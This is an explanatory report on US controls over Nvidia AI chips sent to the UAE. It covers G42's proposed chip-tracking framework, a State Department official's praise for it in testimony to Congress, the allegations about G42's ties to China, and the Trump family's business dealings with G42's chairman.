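# The US State Department's praise for G42's AI chip safeguards

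## Why the United States controls AI chips in the UAE

On 24 February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told a House committee that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had set "a pilot for a potential model" for tracking American AI chips abroad. G42 had announced its plan, the Assurance Compute Framework, the day before, and Helberg stressed that the company had volunteered it, Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*.

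AI chips are processors that do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves, and running the model means passing each request through those numbers. Both jobs can be split into small calculations that these chips do in parallel. Engineers usually call the chips GPUs (graphics processing units), after their original use in computer graphics. The ones that matter most in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belong to the Blackwell line of the American company Nvidia, particularly the GB300. Developers connect tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre to train a large model, so how much AI a country can build depends heavily on how many it can buy. Because American firms design the leading chips, the US government can influence how many a country gets.

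The United States exercises this control through export licences. A licence is the government's permission for a particular export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants the licences and enforces their conditions. When Commerce approved chips for G42 in November 2025, it required the company to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and assigned BIS to monitor compliance, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The State Department handles the diplomacy, raising American concerns with the Emirati government and recruiting partner countries. Helberg was describing that work when he told the committee that the UAE "has worked to address those concerns" about transactions involving China. He can recommend G42 to Congress and other governments, but he cannot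 grant it a licence, and BIS may take a different view of the company.

### Diversion and remote access

In May 2025, as the US government considered a large chip sale to the UAE, Fortune (2025) reported that China hawks in Washington worried China could obtain the chips physically or use them remotely through the cloud.

Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a place or owner the United States has not allowed. For example, a company in Abu Dhabi could lawfully buy a rack of servers, record it as installed, and then sell it to a trader who flies it to Shenzhen. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could in principle discover that the chips were missing.

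Remote access leaves no missing chips for an inspector to find. A laboratory in Beijing could set up a company in a third country, have it open a cloud account with a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and train its model over the internet. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that someone can divert the computing power even if the hardware stays secure. The paper, which followed a visit to the UAE in late 2024, also raises the concern that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could be stolen if American developers store them in data centres abroad.

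The two problems need different evidence. A count of the machines can show whether any are missing, but customer records are needed to show who used them. The two also differ in law, because export rules developed around goods that cross borders. The "end user" of an item is the party that finally receives or uses it, and whether a cloud customer counts as one depends on the rule. BIS addresses the problems separately. On 13 May 2025 it issued guidance to industry on preventing diversion and a separate policy statement on chips used to train AI models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), published the same day, summarises both documents.

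The United States is still concerned about Chinese access to AI technology in third countries. In November 2026, Nvidia halted chip shipments to South-East Asia during a US crackdown on such access in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

Refusing to sell AI chips to the UAE would remove most of the risk, so selling them needs a strong justification. The UAE has money, energy and a serious wish to build AI, and it trades heavily with both the United States and China. Supporters of sales argue that by attaching conditions, Washington can draw the country towards American technology and get security commitments in return, whereas Chinese suppliers may step in if it refuses. Microsoft and Nvidia made much the same argument when they lobbied against the Biden administration's export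 rules. G42 removed Huawei equipment and reportedly sold its Chinese holdings under American pressure, which CSIS counts as a sign that the strategy had worked "for now". The CSIS analysis also warns of substantial risks in sending large numbers of chips to a nondemocratic country with strong ties to China, and it advises Washington to proceed with caution. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can check that the buyer keeps its commitments. If the United States can check, it gains influence without most of the danger, which is why a tracking plan from G42 itself drew an under secretary's attention.

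### G42 and Microsoft

G42 is a technology holding group and the UAE's national champion in AI. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) notes that its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. These ties make it hard to separate G42's promises from those of the Emirati state.

G42's subsidiary Core42 runs the group's cloud and AI infrastructure, so it does most of the daily work of controlling access to the chips. In June 2026, its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, was also G42's acting head of global affairs, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. Another subsidiary, Khazna, builds and leases data centres.

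In April 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and took a seat on its board. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the public terms. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the companies, which the US and UAE governments helped shape. It requires both companies to follow US export law and safeguards against diversion, with financial penalties and arbitration in London if either breaks it. In September 2024 the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE.

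According to Chavez, these protections appear to cover only the Azure environments that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings. If so, they leave out much of the data centre capacity G42 wants, which its executives told the CSIS visitors was 10 to 100 times more than the Microsoft agreement provided for. Helberg's remarks concerned the clusters that G42 owns and uses itself, which these protections would not cover.

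### From the Diffusion Rule to Pax Silica

The Biden administration had planned much broader controls. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world and placed export controls on model weights for the first time, according to the law firm Steptoe. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS never enforced it. G42 still needed licences because earlier controls covered the UAE.

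On 15 May President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus came under the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a new framework between the two governments. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, signed an AI cooperation document to manage chip exports and security, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council.

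The terms made public that week were general. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), the UAE commits to "stringent measures" against diversion, and both governments promise to strengthen know-your-customer checks, which verify customers' identities. The announcement reserves the computing power for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) that Emirati organisations buying controlled technology would work inside a Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a secured computing environment with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. In October 2025, Chavez found that the detailed security conditions and the means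 of enforcing them were still unsettled.

G42 also had to wait for its chips. In October 2025, Washington cleared exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but not for G42. Semafor reported this setback, along with G42's insistence that its safeguards were already good enough. On 19 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42 (2025) announced the next day that the RTE would govern the use of its chips.

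On 14 January 2026 the UAE signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals with partner countries. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands among the other participants. Membership does not replace a BIS authorisation, but it made the UAE a partner in a project run by Helberg's department six weeks before he praised the country's leading AI company to Congress.

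### Quotas and deliveries

The 35,000 chips that Commerce announced it had approved in November are a small part of what the two governments had discussed. Chavez, citing press reports, describes a preliminary agreement under which up to 500,000 Blackwell-generation chips a year could go to the UAE, with 400,000 for American firms operating there and 100,000 for G42. The approval equals 7 per cent of that yearly ceiling, or 35 per cent of G42's share, which is the fairer comparison. Unlike the approval, these larger figures are reported terms of a negotiation.

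G42's approval would also fill only about a third of the first 200 megawatts of the campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, estimates that those 200 megawatts would hold as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. A GB300 does about two and a half times the work of an H100 on Nvidia's specifications, so that is roughly 100,000 GB300s. The other two-thirds or so would have to come through American partners, further licences, or the BIS rule of July 2026 that lets G42 receive such chips without individual licences.

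The number of chips that have arrived is not public. On 8 May 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington that the "first batch of advanced chips" had arrived and that others would follow, as quoted in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). In the quoted remarks, he gave no quantity and named no recipient. He presumably meant the first chips under the 2025 partnership, because Microsoft had already accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the UAE under Biden-era licences, according to Fortune (2025). The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE* reports that Microsoft won permission in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. The A100 is an older and much weaker chip than the GB300, so the shipment would contain far fewer GB300s.

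Future supply depends partly on events at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, fell from power in November 2026. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects the company to honour its Gulf contracts while paying more attention to end-use checks. According to Hancock, Gulf governments' more immediate worry is that the upheaval will make Washington slower to approve further exports.

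### The state of the campus

The full 5-gigawatt campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Its first large component is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimates that 700,000 homes use about one gigawatt.

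Official statements give different capacities for the opening stage. In May 2025, Al Otaiba spoke of 200 megawatts in 2026. That December, Al Mubarak said the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). By June 2026, the UAE Embassy was promising 500 megawatts by the end of the year (*UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership*, 2026). The difference may be partly one of scope, since the embassy's figure covers the whole campus and Al Mubarak's covers only Stargate. But Al Otaiba's figure of 200 was also for the whole campus, and the embassy did not identify the other 300 megawatts. For Stargate UAE, 200 megawatts is the better-supported figure.

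It is still unconfirmed whether even that much is running. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI still counted zero megawatts in operation and projected 200 for December and the full gigawatt around January 2028. Its latest satellite image was a year old, and it estimated the date for the first two buildings by comparing them with a similar, delayed data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

The rest of the campus may be spread across several sites. Officials began to reconsider the plan for a single site of 10 square miles after Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them perhaps underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 replied that work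 was going ahead as planned and that the details were under continuous review. If the sources are right, inspectors will have to visit several guarded sites instead of the one planned in 2025.

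## What G42 announced and what Helberg told Congress

On 23 February 2026, G42 announced "its intent to develop and implement" a framework for securing the American AI chips in its data centres. The plan combines a shared view of where the chips are and how they are used, a secured environment for running them, and cryptographic records of the work they do. G42 also presented the plan as a "replicable blueprint" for other Pax Silica countries, and possibly for some outside the group.

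### Location, control and use

G42 calls the shared view a common operating picture (COP), a military term for a single display of where forces are that several commands can consult at once. G42's version would give "continuous, verifiable visibility" into where its advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. A chip in the right place can still fail the last check if a barred customer is using it remotely.

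The hardest part of that promise to meet is that the checks be "continuous". Export compliance has traditionally relied on paperwork at the time of sale and on occasional visits. If an inspector counts the chips in March and comes back in September, nobody outside the company is watching in between. G42 wants to build the checks into the computing infrastructure, which could make that gap much shorter, depending on how often the system reports. G42 did not say how often that would be.

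### The secured environment and the tracking

The chips are to run inside the RTE, which G42 describes in the present tense as an existing system. It "includes" physical and digital access controls, staff screening, constant monitoring and logging, and ways of separating controlled work from everything else. G42 says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and UAE governments, with controls that follow the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes this catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. Following its principles is a looser standard than passing an assessment against the controls, and G42 named no assessor. In November 2025 G42 had called the RTE "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, which does not make clear who approved it.

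The cryptographic tracking is further off. It protects records of computer use with digital signatures and similar methods, so that an auditor can detect later changes. G42 "intends to deploy" it across its regulated clusters to record how much computing they do and to give assurance about where each job came from and whether it was authorised.

G42 says the tracking will work at "token-level", which is ambiguous because it did not define the term. In a language model, a token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies count tokens to bill their customers. In computer security, a token is a digital credential that a person or program presents to gain access. If G42 means pieces of text, the tracking would show how much work the models did, which fits its phrase "compute utilization". If it means credentials, the tracking could trace each job back to an authorised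 user, which fits its phrase "authorized application". G42 may intend both.

### What the statement leaves open

Apart from its description of the RTE, the statement is almost entirely about future work. The framework "is designed to" verify location and "is being designed to" provide assurance about workloads. Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, said "we plan to embed" compliance in the architecture. By G42's own account, it had a secured environment in February and intended to add a layer of monitoring to it.

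G42's earlier statements make it harder to tell how much of this was new. In October 2025 a G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company's existing security frameworks already provided "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". In November, when it welcomed its chip approval, G42 said the licensing built on a common operating picture "developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration", but in February it said its framework "will establish" one. The statements would be consistent if G42 meant a shared understanding between the two governments in November and a monitoring system in February, but it has not explained the change.

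G42 used the word "verifiable", but the February statement names no outside auditor. It also gives no timetable, technical specification, number of chips or list of sites, and it does not cover what would happen if the monitoring found a problem. Some of these omissions are understandable, because companies seldom put a specification in a press release and publishing the details of a security system can help an attacker. Naming an auditor or a completion date would carry little of that risk, though. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the project is late or ask anyone independent whether it works.

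### The hearing of 24 February

Helberg appeared the next morning before the full House Foreign Affairs Committee, at a hearing titled "Advancing National Security through Commercial Diplomacy". He was the only witness, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*. He spoke mainly about Pax Silica, and G42 took up a small part of the session. Representative Young Kim, a California Republican, praised the initiative in her opening remarks but did not mention G42 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Rep. Young Kim Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, 2026).

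Helberg seems to have raised G42 himself in his prepared testimony. The evidence is an AI-generated summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *State Department Witness Says New "Paxilica" Coalition Will Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), which misspells both his name and the initiative's. According to the summary, he described a pilot that would use cryptographic tracking and "real-time verifications" to protect American technology, and said that "if successful, this framework could scale across" the Pax Silica countries.

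Helberg's better-known remarks appear to come from the questioning. Combs reported that Helberg called the announcement significant because a large company was acting "on a voluntary basis" to adopt "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications". Helberg said G42 had "agreed to build" the common operating picture, which could give American policymakers "total transparency". It could also assure them, he said, that nobody was improperly using the clusters G42 owns and uses in the UAE.

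Helberg's praise is stronger in *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a news report that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted the next day. There he calls the system "unprecedented" and "incredibly positive". In Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, he says only that the approach "could be" unprecedented.

Accounts of the prepared testimony also differ. Helberg gives average growth in Pax Silica countries as 4.7 per cent in IANS's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* but 3 to 4 per cent in Citizen Portal's summary, and the two accounts quote different opening lines. One may follow a written text and the other his speech. The safest quotations are those that appear in two sources. "Total transparency" is in both Combs and MEXC, and the hope that the framework could "scale across" Pax Silica is in both MEXC and Citizen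 Portal.

It is less clear which members he was answering. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the committee, asked about the goals of Pax Silica, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Michael McCaul Discusses AI Supply Chain Security with Under Secretary Jacob Helberg*. MEXC reports that a Democratic congresswoman, whom it does not name, asked about G42's past ties to China, and that Democrats also pressed Helberg about an Emirati investment in a Trump family business. He defended the UAE on both. He also called the number of chips in the US-UAE partnership "obviously substantial" and said he knew of no plans to authorise more.

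David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS and was the official best placed to discuss it, testified that day at another hearing, before the committee's South and Central Asia subcommittee, according to the Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2026).

### Where Helberg went further than G42

Helberg claimed more for the framework than G42 did, especially about who gets to see the results. He spoke of total transparency for American policymakers. G42 promised visibility without saying for whom, and "structured engagement channels" with unnamed "relevant regulatory authorities". Such a channel could be a live screen at BIS headquarters or a meeting twice a year.

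Helberg also spoke of verifying end users, whereas G42 wrote of "authorized end-use", which concerns what the chips are used for rather than who uses them. A company can log that a job was ordinary model training without knowing whose job it was. The RTE's "strict authorization protocols" may well cover customers' identities, but the statement does not mention customers.

Helberg's wording was narrower than G42's on one point. He referred to clusters that G42 both owns and uses, whereas G42 wrote of advanced American chips "operating within its infrastructure", which could include machines it houses for other companies. The difference matters for projects such as Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI.

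"Voluntary" also needs qualifying. The Commerce Department had already attached security and reporting requirements to G42's chips in November, and G42 presents the RTE as a way of meeting "license obligations". Only the measures that go beyond those obligations can be voluntary, probably the live shared view and the cryptographic tracking. Even those may not be entirely voluntary, because Helberg's phrase "agreed to build" suggests that American officials had discussed the plan with G42 beforehand. The distinction matters because a company can usually drop a voluntary measure unless a regulator writes it into a licence or a rule.

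### Whose promise, and whose praise

G42 made the commitment to the framework, although a photo caption in Combs's article calls it "the UAE's commitment." The Emirati government had separately signed the Pax Silica declaration in January and had helped guide the RTE. The company and the government are easy to confuse because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. G42's commitment covers its own infrastructure. It does not bind other Emirati buyers of American chips or require the government to admit American inspectors.

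The headline on the same article credits the praise to the White House, but Helberg was speaking as a State Department official. The headline has some basis, since he is a Trump appointee and was defending the administration's policy. His office runs the diplomatic initiative he was discussing, so he had an interest in presenting an early success for it.

Helberg was describing an untested system that G42 had announced the day before. In the fuller quotations he hedged much as G42 had, with "pilot", "potential", "could" and "if successful", but headlines left out most of those words. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* was more accurate than most because it called the system a project. When Helberg told the committee that "we did a very thorough due diligence", he was answering the question about G42's ties to China, not one about the tracking technology.

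### The claims to test

"Total transparency" bundles together several claims, and some could turn out true while others fail. Each can also be at a different stage. G42 may have announced a safeguard without running it, or be running it without any outsider having shown that it works. Someone judging the framework would need to test these claims separately:

1. G42 is a suitable company to hold the chips. Its break with China has to be real and lasting, and American officials must have reached their view of the company on the evidence, whatever business its chairman's associates do with the Trump family.
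2. The chips are in the buildings where G42 says they are, and under its control. Testing this takes a source of information other than G42's own inventory.
3. Only approved people and organisations can use the chips. That includes customers who connect over the internet and may be hiding who owns them.
4. The records of use are complete and accurate. A digital signature can reveal that someone changed a record afterwards, but it cannot reveal a job that G42 never recorded.
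5. US officials can see those records in enough detail, and soon enough, to notice a breach and act on it.
6. G42 would pay a price for breaking its promises. This became more pressing in July 2026, when BIS let the company receive such chips without individual licences, which can carry security and reporting conditions.
7. The framework would work in other countries, including ones where the chips' owner has less money than G42, or less reason to please Washington.

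## Vetting G42 and the interests around it

G42 would install the monitoring, keep the records and pass the results to American officials, so the US government first has to decide whether it can rely on the company. Technical checks can reduce the need for trust, but G42 had not yet built most of them when Helberg praised the plan. The company's history with China therefore matters, as does the independence of the Americans who vouched for it.

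### The allegations

The New York Times examined G42's Chinese connections in November 2023. On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to the Commerce Secretary that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He singled out its relationships with the Chinese telecoms and computing company Huawei and the genetics company BGI. The Commerce Department had already put BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List, which names organisations that American firms generally need a licence to supply. Gallagher asked the department to consider adding G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates to the list.

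Much of his letter concerned G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Gallagher wrote that Xiao had held senior posts at a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati surveillance company, and was executive director of that subsidiary's Beijing offshoot. Even without a Chinese connection, DarkMatter would be a problem for G42, which is asking Washington to rely on its monitoring. CSIS recounts reports that DarkMatter took part in covert hacking of journalists and activists, and that G42 absorbed large parts of it after a scandal in 2019.

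Gallagher relied on press reports and "documents reviewed by the Committee", which the published letter does not include. He asked for an investigation and did not show that G42 had passed controlled American technology to China. Commerce has since approved chips for G42. If it sent Gallagher the explanation he demanded, neither side seems to have published it.

In its *Statement on the New York Times article*, G42 "categorically" denied the allegations. It called partnerships with Chinese companies normal for a global technology business, and said its strategy in advanced technology since 2022 had been to align with American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) dates the statement to 11 January.

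The dates do not fit that account easily. In December 2023, Xiao was still promising to phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023). By G42's own account, it had sold its stakes in three Chinese technology companies only the month before. G42 may have meant that it stopped seeking new Chinese partners in 2022 and took longer to leave the old ones, but it did not say so.

The most serious allegation also concerns 2022. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned that year that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China's military extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The Financial Times could not establish whether G42 knew that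 the military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The intelligence remains secret, and Middle East Eye's article includes no response from G42.

Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* goes further than that reporting by describing the technology as American, whereas the Financial Times headline it cites refers to "UAE technology". The difference matters because passing on controlled American technology could have broken US export law.

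### What G42 says it gave up

The removal of Huawei equipment is the best-supported part of G42's account. Huawei had supplied servers and other hardware for G42's data centres. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although a representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials told the researchers that their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed and discarded. This is outside confirmation, but Microsoft had invested in G42 and wanted Washington to approve chip exports, and its staff could vouch only for the sites they visited.

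The evidence on investments is weaker. G42 told CSIS that in November 2023 it had sold its passive stakes in ByteDance, which created TikTok, and in the hardware makers xFusion and Honor. Its $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, told the Financial Times in February 2024 that it had given up all its Chinese investments. Gallagher welcomed the news. But in July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees. CSIS judged the transfer "more of a reorganization than true divestment".

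The CSIS researchers also found it odd that China, which had retaliated against other countries, had not complained publicly about the lost business. They speculated that the Chinese and UAE governments might have a quiet understanding, but Beijing may simply have decided that a public quarrel would push the UAE closer to Washington.

Some other Emirati companies kept their Chinese partners. The state telecoms company e& signed an agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covers its networks and data centres. Emirati officials told CSIS that they meant to separate from China in AI while continuing to trade with it in other sectors, and one strategist called a complete break "anathema".

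G42's divestments did not satisfy everyone in Congress. In July 2024 Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House's foreign affairs and China committees, told the White House that G42 and its affiliates still had "active ties" to organisations linked to China. They wrote that some of these organisations were working to evade American sanctions and export controls, but their letter does not name them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). That November the think tank INSS (2024) wrote that G42 still had connections with BGI, the drug company Sinopharm and the internet company Tencent. G42's denial in January predates both claims.

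McCaul and Moolenaar asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to examine G42's Chinese ties before the company received any technology. No such assessment appears to be public.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the CIA had sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether the United States could trust G42 with advanced technology. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the story, *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, the officer examined G42's leadership, technology partners and security practices, then told Emirati officials what changes Washington wanted. G42 later reduced its exposure to China, replaced Chinese technology and accepted further security requirements, and the operation helped to ease American suspicions.

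This is the best public sign that the US government checked G42's story against its own sources. But it comes from a newspaper account of secret work, and the officer's conclusions are unpublished. He was also judging the company while helping it to pass, and those two roles could conflict.

### Helberg's due diligence

Helberg cited "very thorough due diligence" and said in the same answer that "to the best of his knowledge" G42's past ties to China had been severed, MEXC reported. He added that the UAE government had taken "verifiable steps" to address American concerns "when they were presented".

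The qualification about his knowledge is normal caution for an official giving testimony. The second part of his answer is narrower than it sounds. He credited the steps to the UAE government, although the question was about G42, and he described a process that starts when Washington raises a concern. Such a process can deal only with Chinese connections that American officials have already found.

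An earlier case, unrelated to G42 or AI, also shows why someone should check the corrections. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected had a military purpose. According to Middle East Eye, leaked American intelligence suggested in 2023 that construction was continuing.

Helberg did not explain who could verify the steps. Outsiders can read G42's statements, the CSIS interviews and press reports based largely on unnamed officials. To check the divestments, they would also need the buyers' names, the sale dates and the current owners of the shares. To check the equipment removal, they would need an inventory of every site before and after, preferably by an auditor G42 had not chosen. None of this seems to be public, and neither does the due diligence itself. Emirati officials have since reportedly promised that American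 investors will own most of G42. That could give Washington a better view of the company, but it would not document what happened in 2023.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because intelligence agencies protect their sources and companies protect the terms of their sales. But the State Department could probably have said which agency did the review, when the review finished, and which companies it covered without revealing sources or sale terms.

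Combs ended his article on Helberg's praise with Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who found it "hard to see" how Commerce could approve "these sales" to companies with ties to Chinese security services. The paragraph just before it is about exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, so McGuire was almost certainly talking about Chinese buyers. His remark is therefore not evidence about G42, though it could easily be mistaken for expert criticism of the company.

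### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

Due diligence is more convincing when those responsible for it have no stake in the result. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a deal to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The buyer was Aryam Investment, a company linked to the sheikh. The deal was secret until the Wall Street Journal revealed it a year later.

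Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) gives the main terms. Eric Trump, the president's son, made the agreement for World Liberty. The first instalment was $250 million, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities. At least $31 million was to go to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. A World Liberty spokesperson confirmed the sale to Weiss (2026), in *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*.

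G42 was not the buyer, but Weiss reported that the two men who signed for the sheikh also held top positions at the company, which did not immediately respond to his request for comment. Senate Banking Democrats, citing press reports, write that Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the investment, and that another G42 executive became an adviser. If so, the head of a company under American scrutiny was helping to oversee a business partly owned by the president's family.

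A second transaction was larger, but World Liberty received less of the benefit. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. MGX is a state-backed investment firm that G42 helped found and Sheikh Tahnoon heads. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. The issuer typically takes in a dollar for each token, invests the money safely and keeps the interest until a holder cashes the token in.

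Binance therefore received the investment, while World Liberty could earn interest on the dollars behind the tokens. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 per cent return would produce $80 million a year, about $30 million of which would go to the Trump family. That income would last only while someone held the tokens, and Binance still held more than $2 billion of them in July 2025.

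The chip decisions fall on both sides of these deals:

| Date | Business deals | Chip decisions |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | | The Biden administration lets Microsoft export advanced chips to its own facility in the UAE |
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty | |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use USD1 for its Binance investment | |
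| 13–15 May 2025 | | The Trump administration drops the Diffusion Rule; reports describe a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 chips a year, including 100,000 for G42 |
| October 2025 | | Washington clears exports to the UAE for American companies, but not for G42 |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commerce authorises up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, for G42 |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the Aryam deal | |
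| 14 July 2026 | | BIS publishes the rule that lets G42 receive such chips without individual licences |

The July rule also promises to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

### What the timing can and cannot show

Democrats in Congress infer that the money bought favourable treatment. Senate Banking Democrats list ten actions since March 2025 that they say benefited the UAE and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. House Oversight Democrats add that the chip decision overrode intelligence concerns about G42's ties to Huawei and the Chinese military.

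Both groups overstate parts of the case. House Oversight Democrats treat the 500,000 chips as an approved sale, but that figure comes from a preliminary agreement. Senate Banking Democrats count the announcement of the Assurance Compute Framework among the administration's ten actions, although G42 made it. They also leave out the October decision that passed over G42, and a list of only favourable decisions can make any investor look influential. Their stronger objection is that G42, by running the framework, can shape the standards to suit its own interest in buying chips. That would be a problem even if the Trump family had no business with Sheikh Tahnoon.

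World Liberty's spokesperson told Weiss that any claim of a link between the Aryam deal and chip policy was "100% false". The White House said there was no conflict because the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children. The trust may keep Trump out of daily business decisions, but his family can still profit, and one of the children managing it made the deal with the sheikh's representatives. World Liberty and the White House were still denying a conflict in late November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

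Helberg gave a different defence at the February hearing. He said the accusation assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, an assumption he called "totally not true because we want to export AI chips".

Good evidence supports part of this. Microsoft's export approval, reported by Nover (2024), came before the Aryam deal, and Semafor noted that G42 had obtained licences for Nvidia chips under Biden. Humain, the Saudi company, received the same allowance as G42 on the same day in November 2025 without Aryam's stake in World Liberty. The Trump administration had also dropped the Diffusion Rule for every country, so a general wish to sell more chips explains a lot.

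The administration could have sent chips to the UAE through American companies alone, as it did in October 2025. According to Middle East Eye, the Wall Street Journal had reported that some officials wanted to cut off G42's direct access. Helberg's answer does not explain why the administration decided against this, or how officials settled on the number of chips and the conditions attached to them.

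The dates show that the president's relatives had a large financial connection to G42's chairman when the administration made these decisions, and that the public did not know about the 49 per cent stake when Commerce approved G42's chips. They cannot show whether the officials who handled the approval knew about the stake, or whether they would have decided differently without it. G42 waited ten months after the deal for its first approval under Trump and was passed over during that time. This suggests that the deal did not simply buy the approval, but resistance inside the government could also have delayed a favour.

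The delay has another possible explanation. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Commerce reportedly authorised the sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its pledges to invest in the United States. If so, money did affect the approval, but through open bargaining over investment in the American economy.

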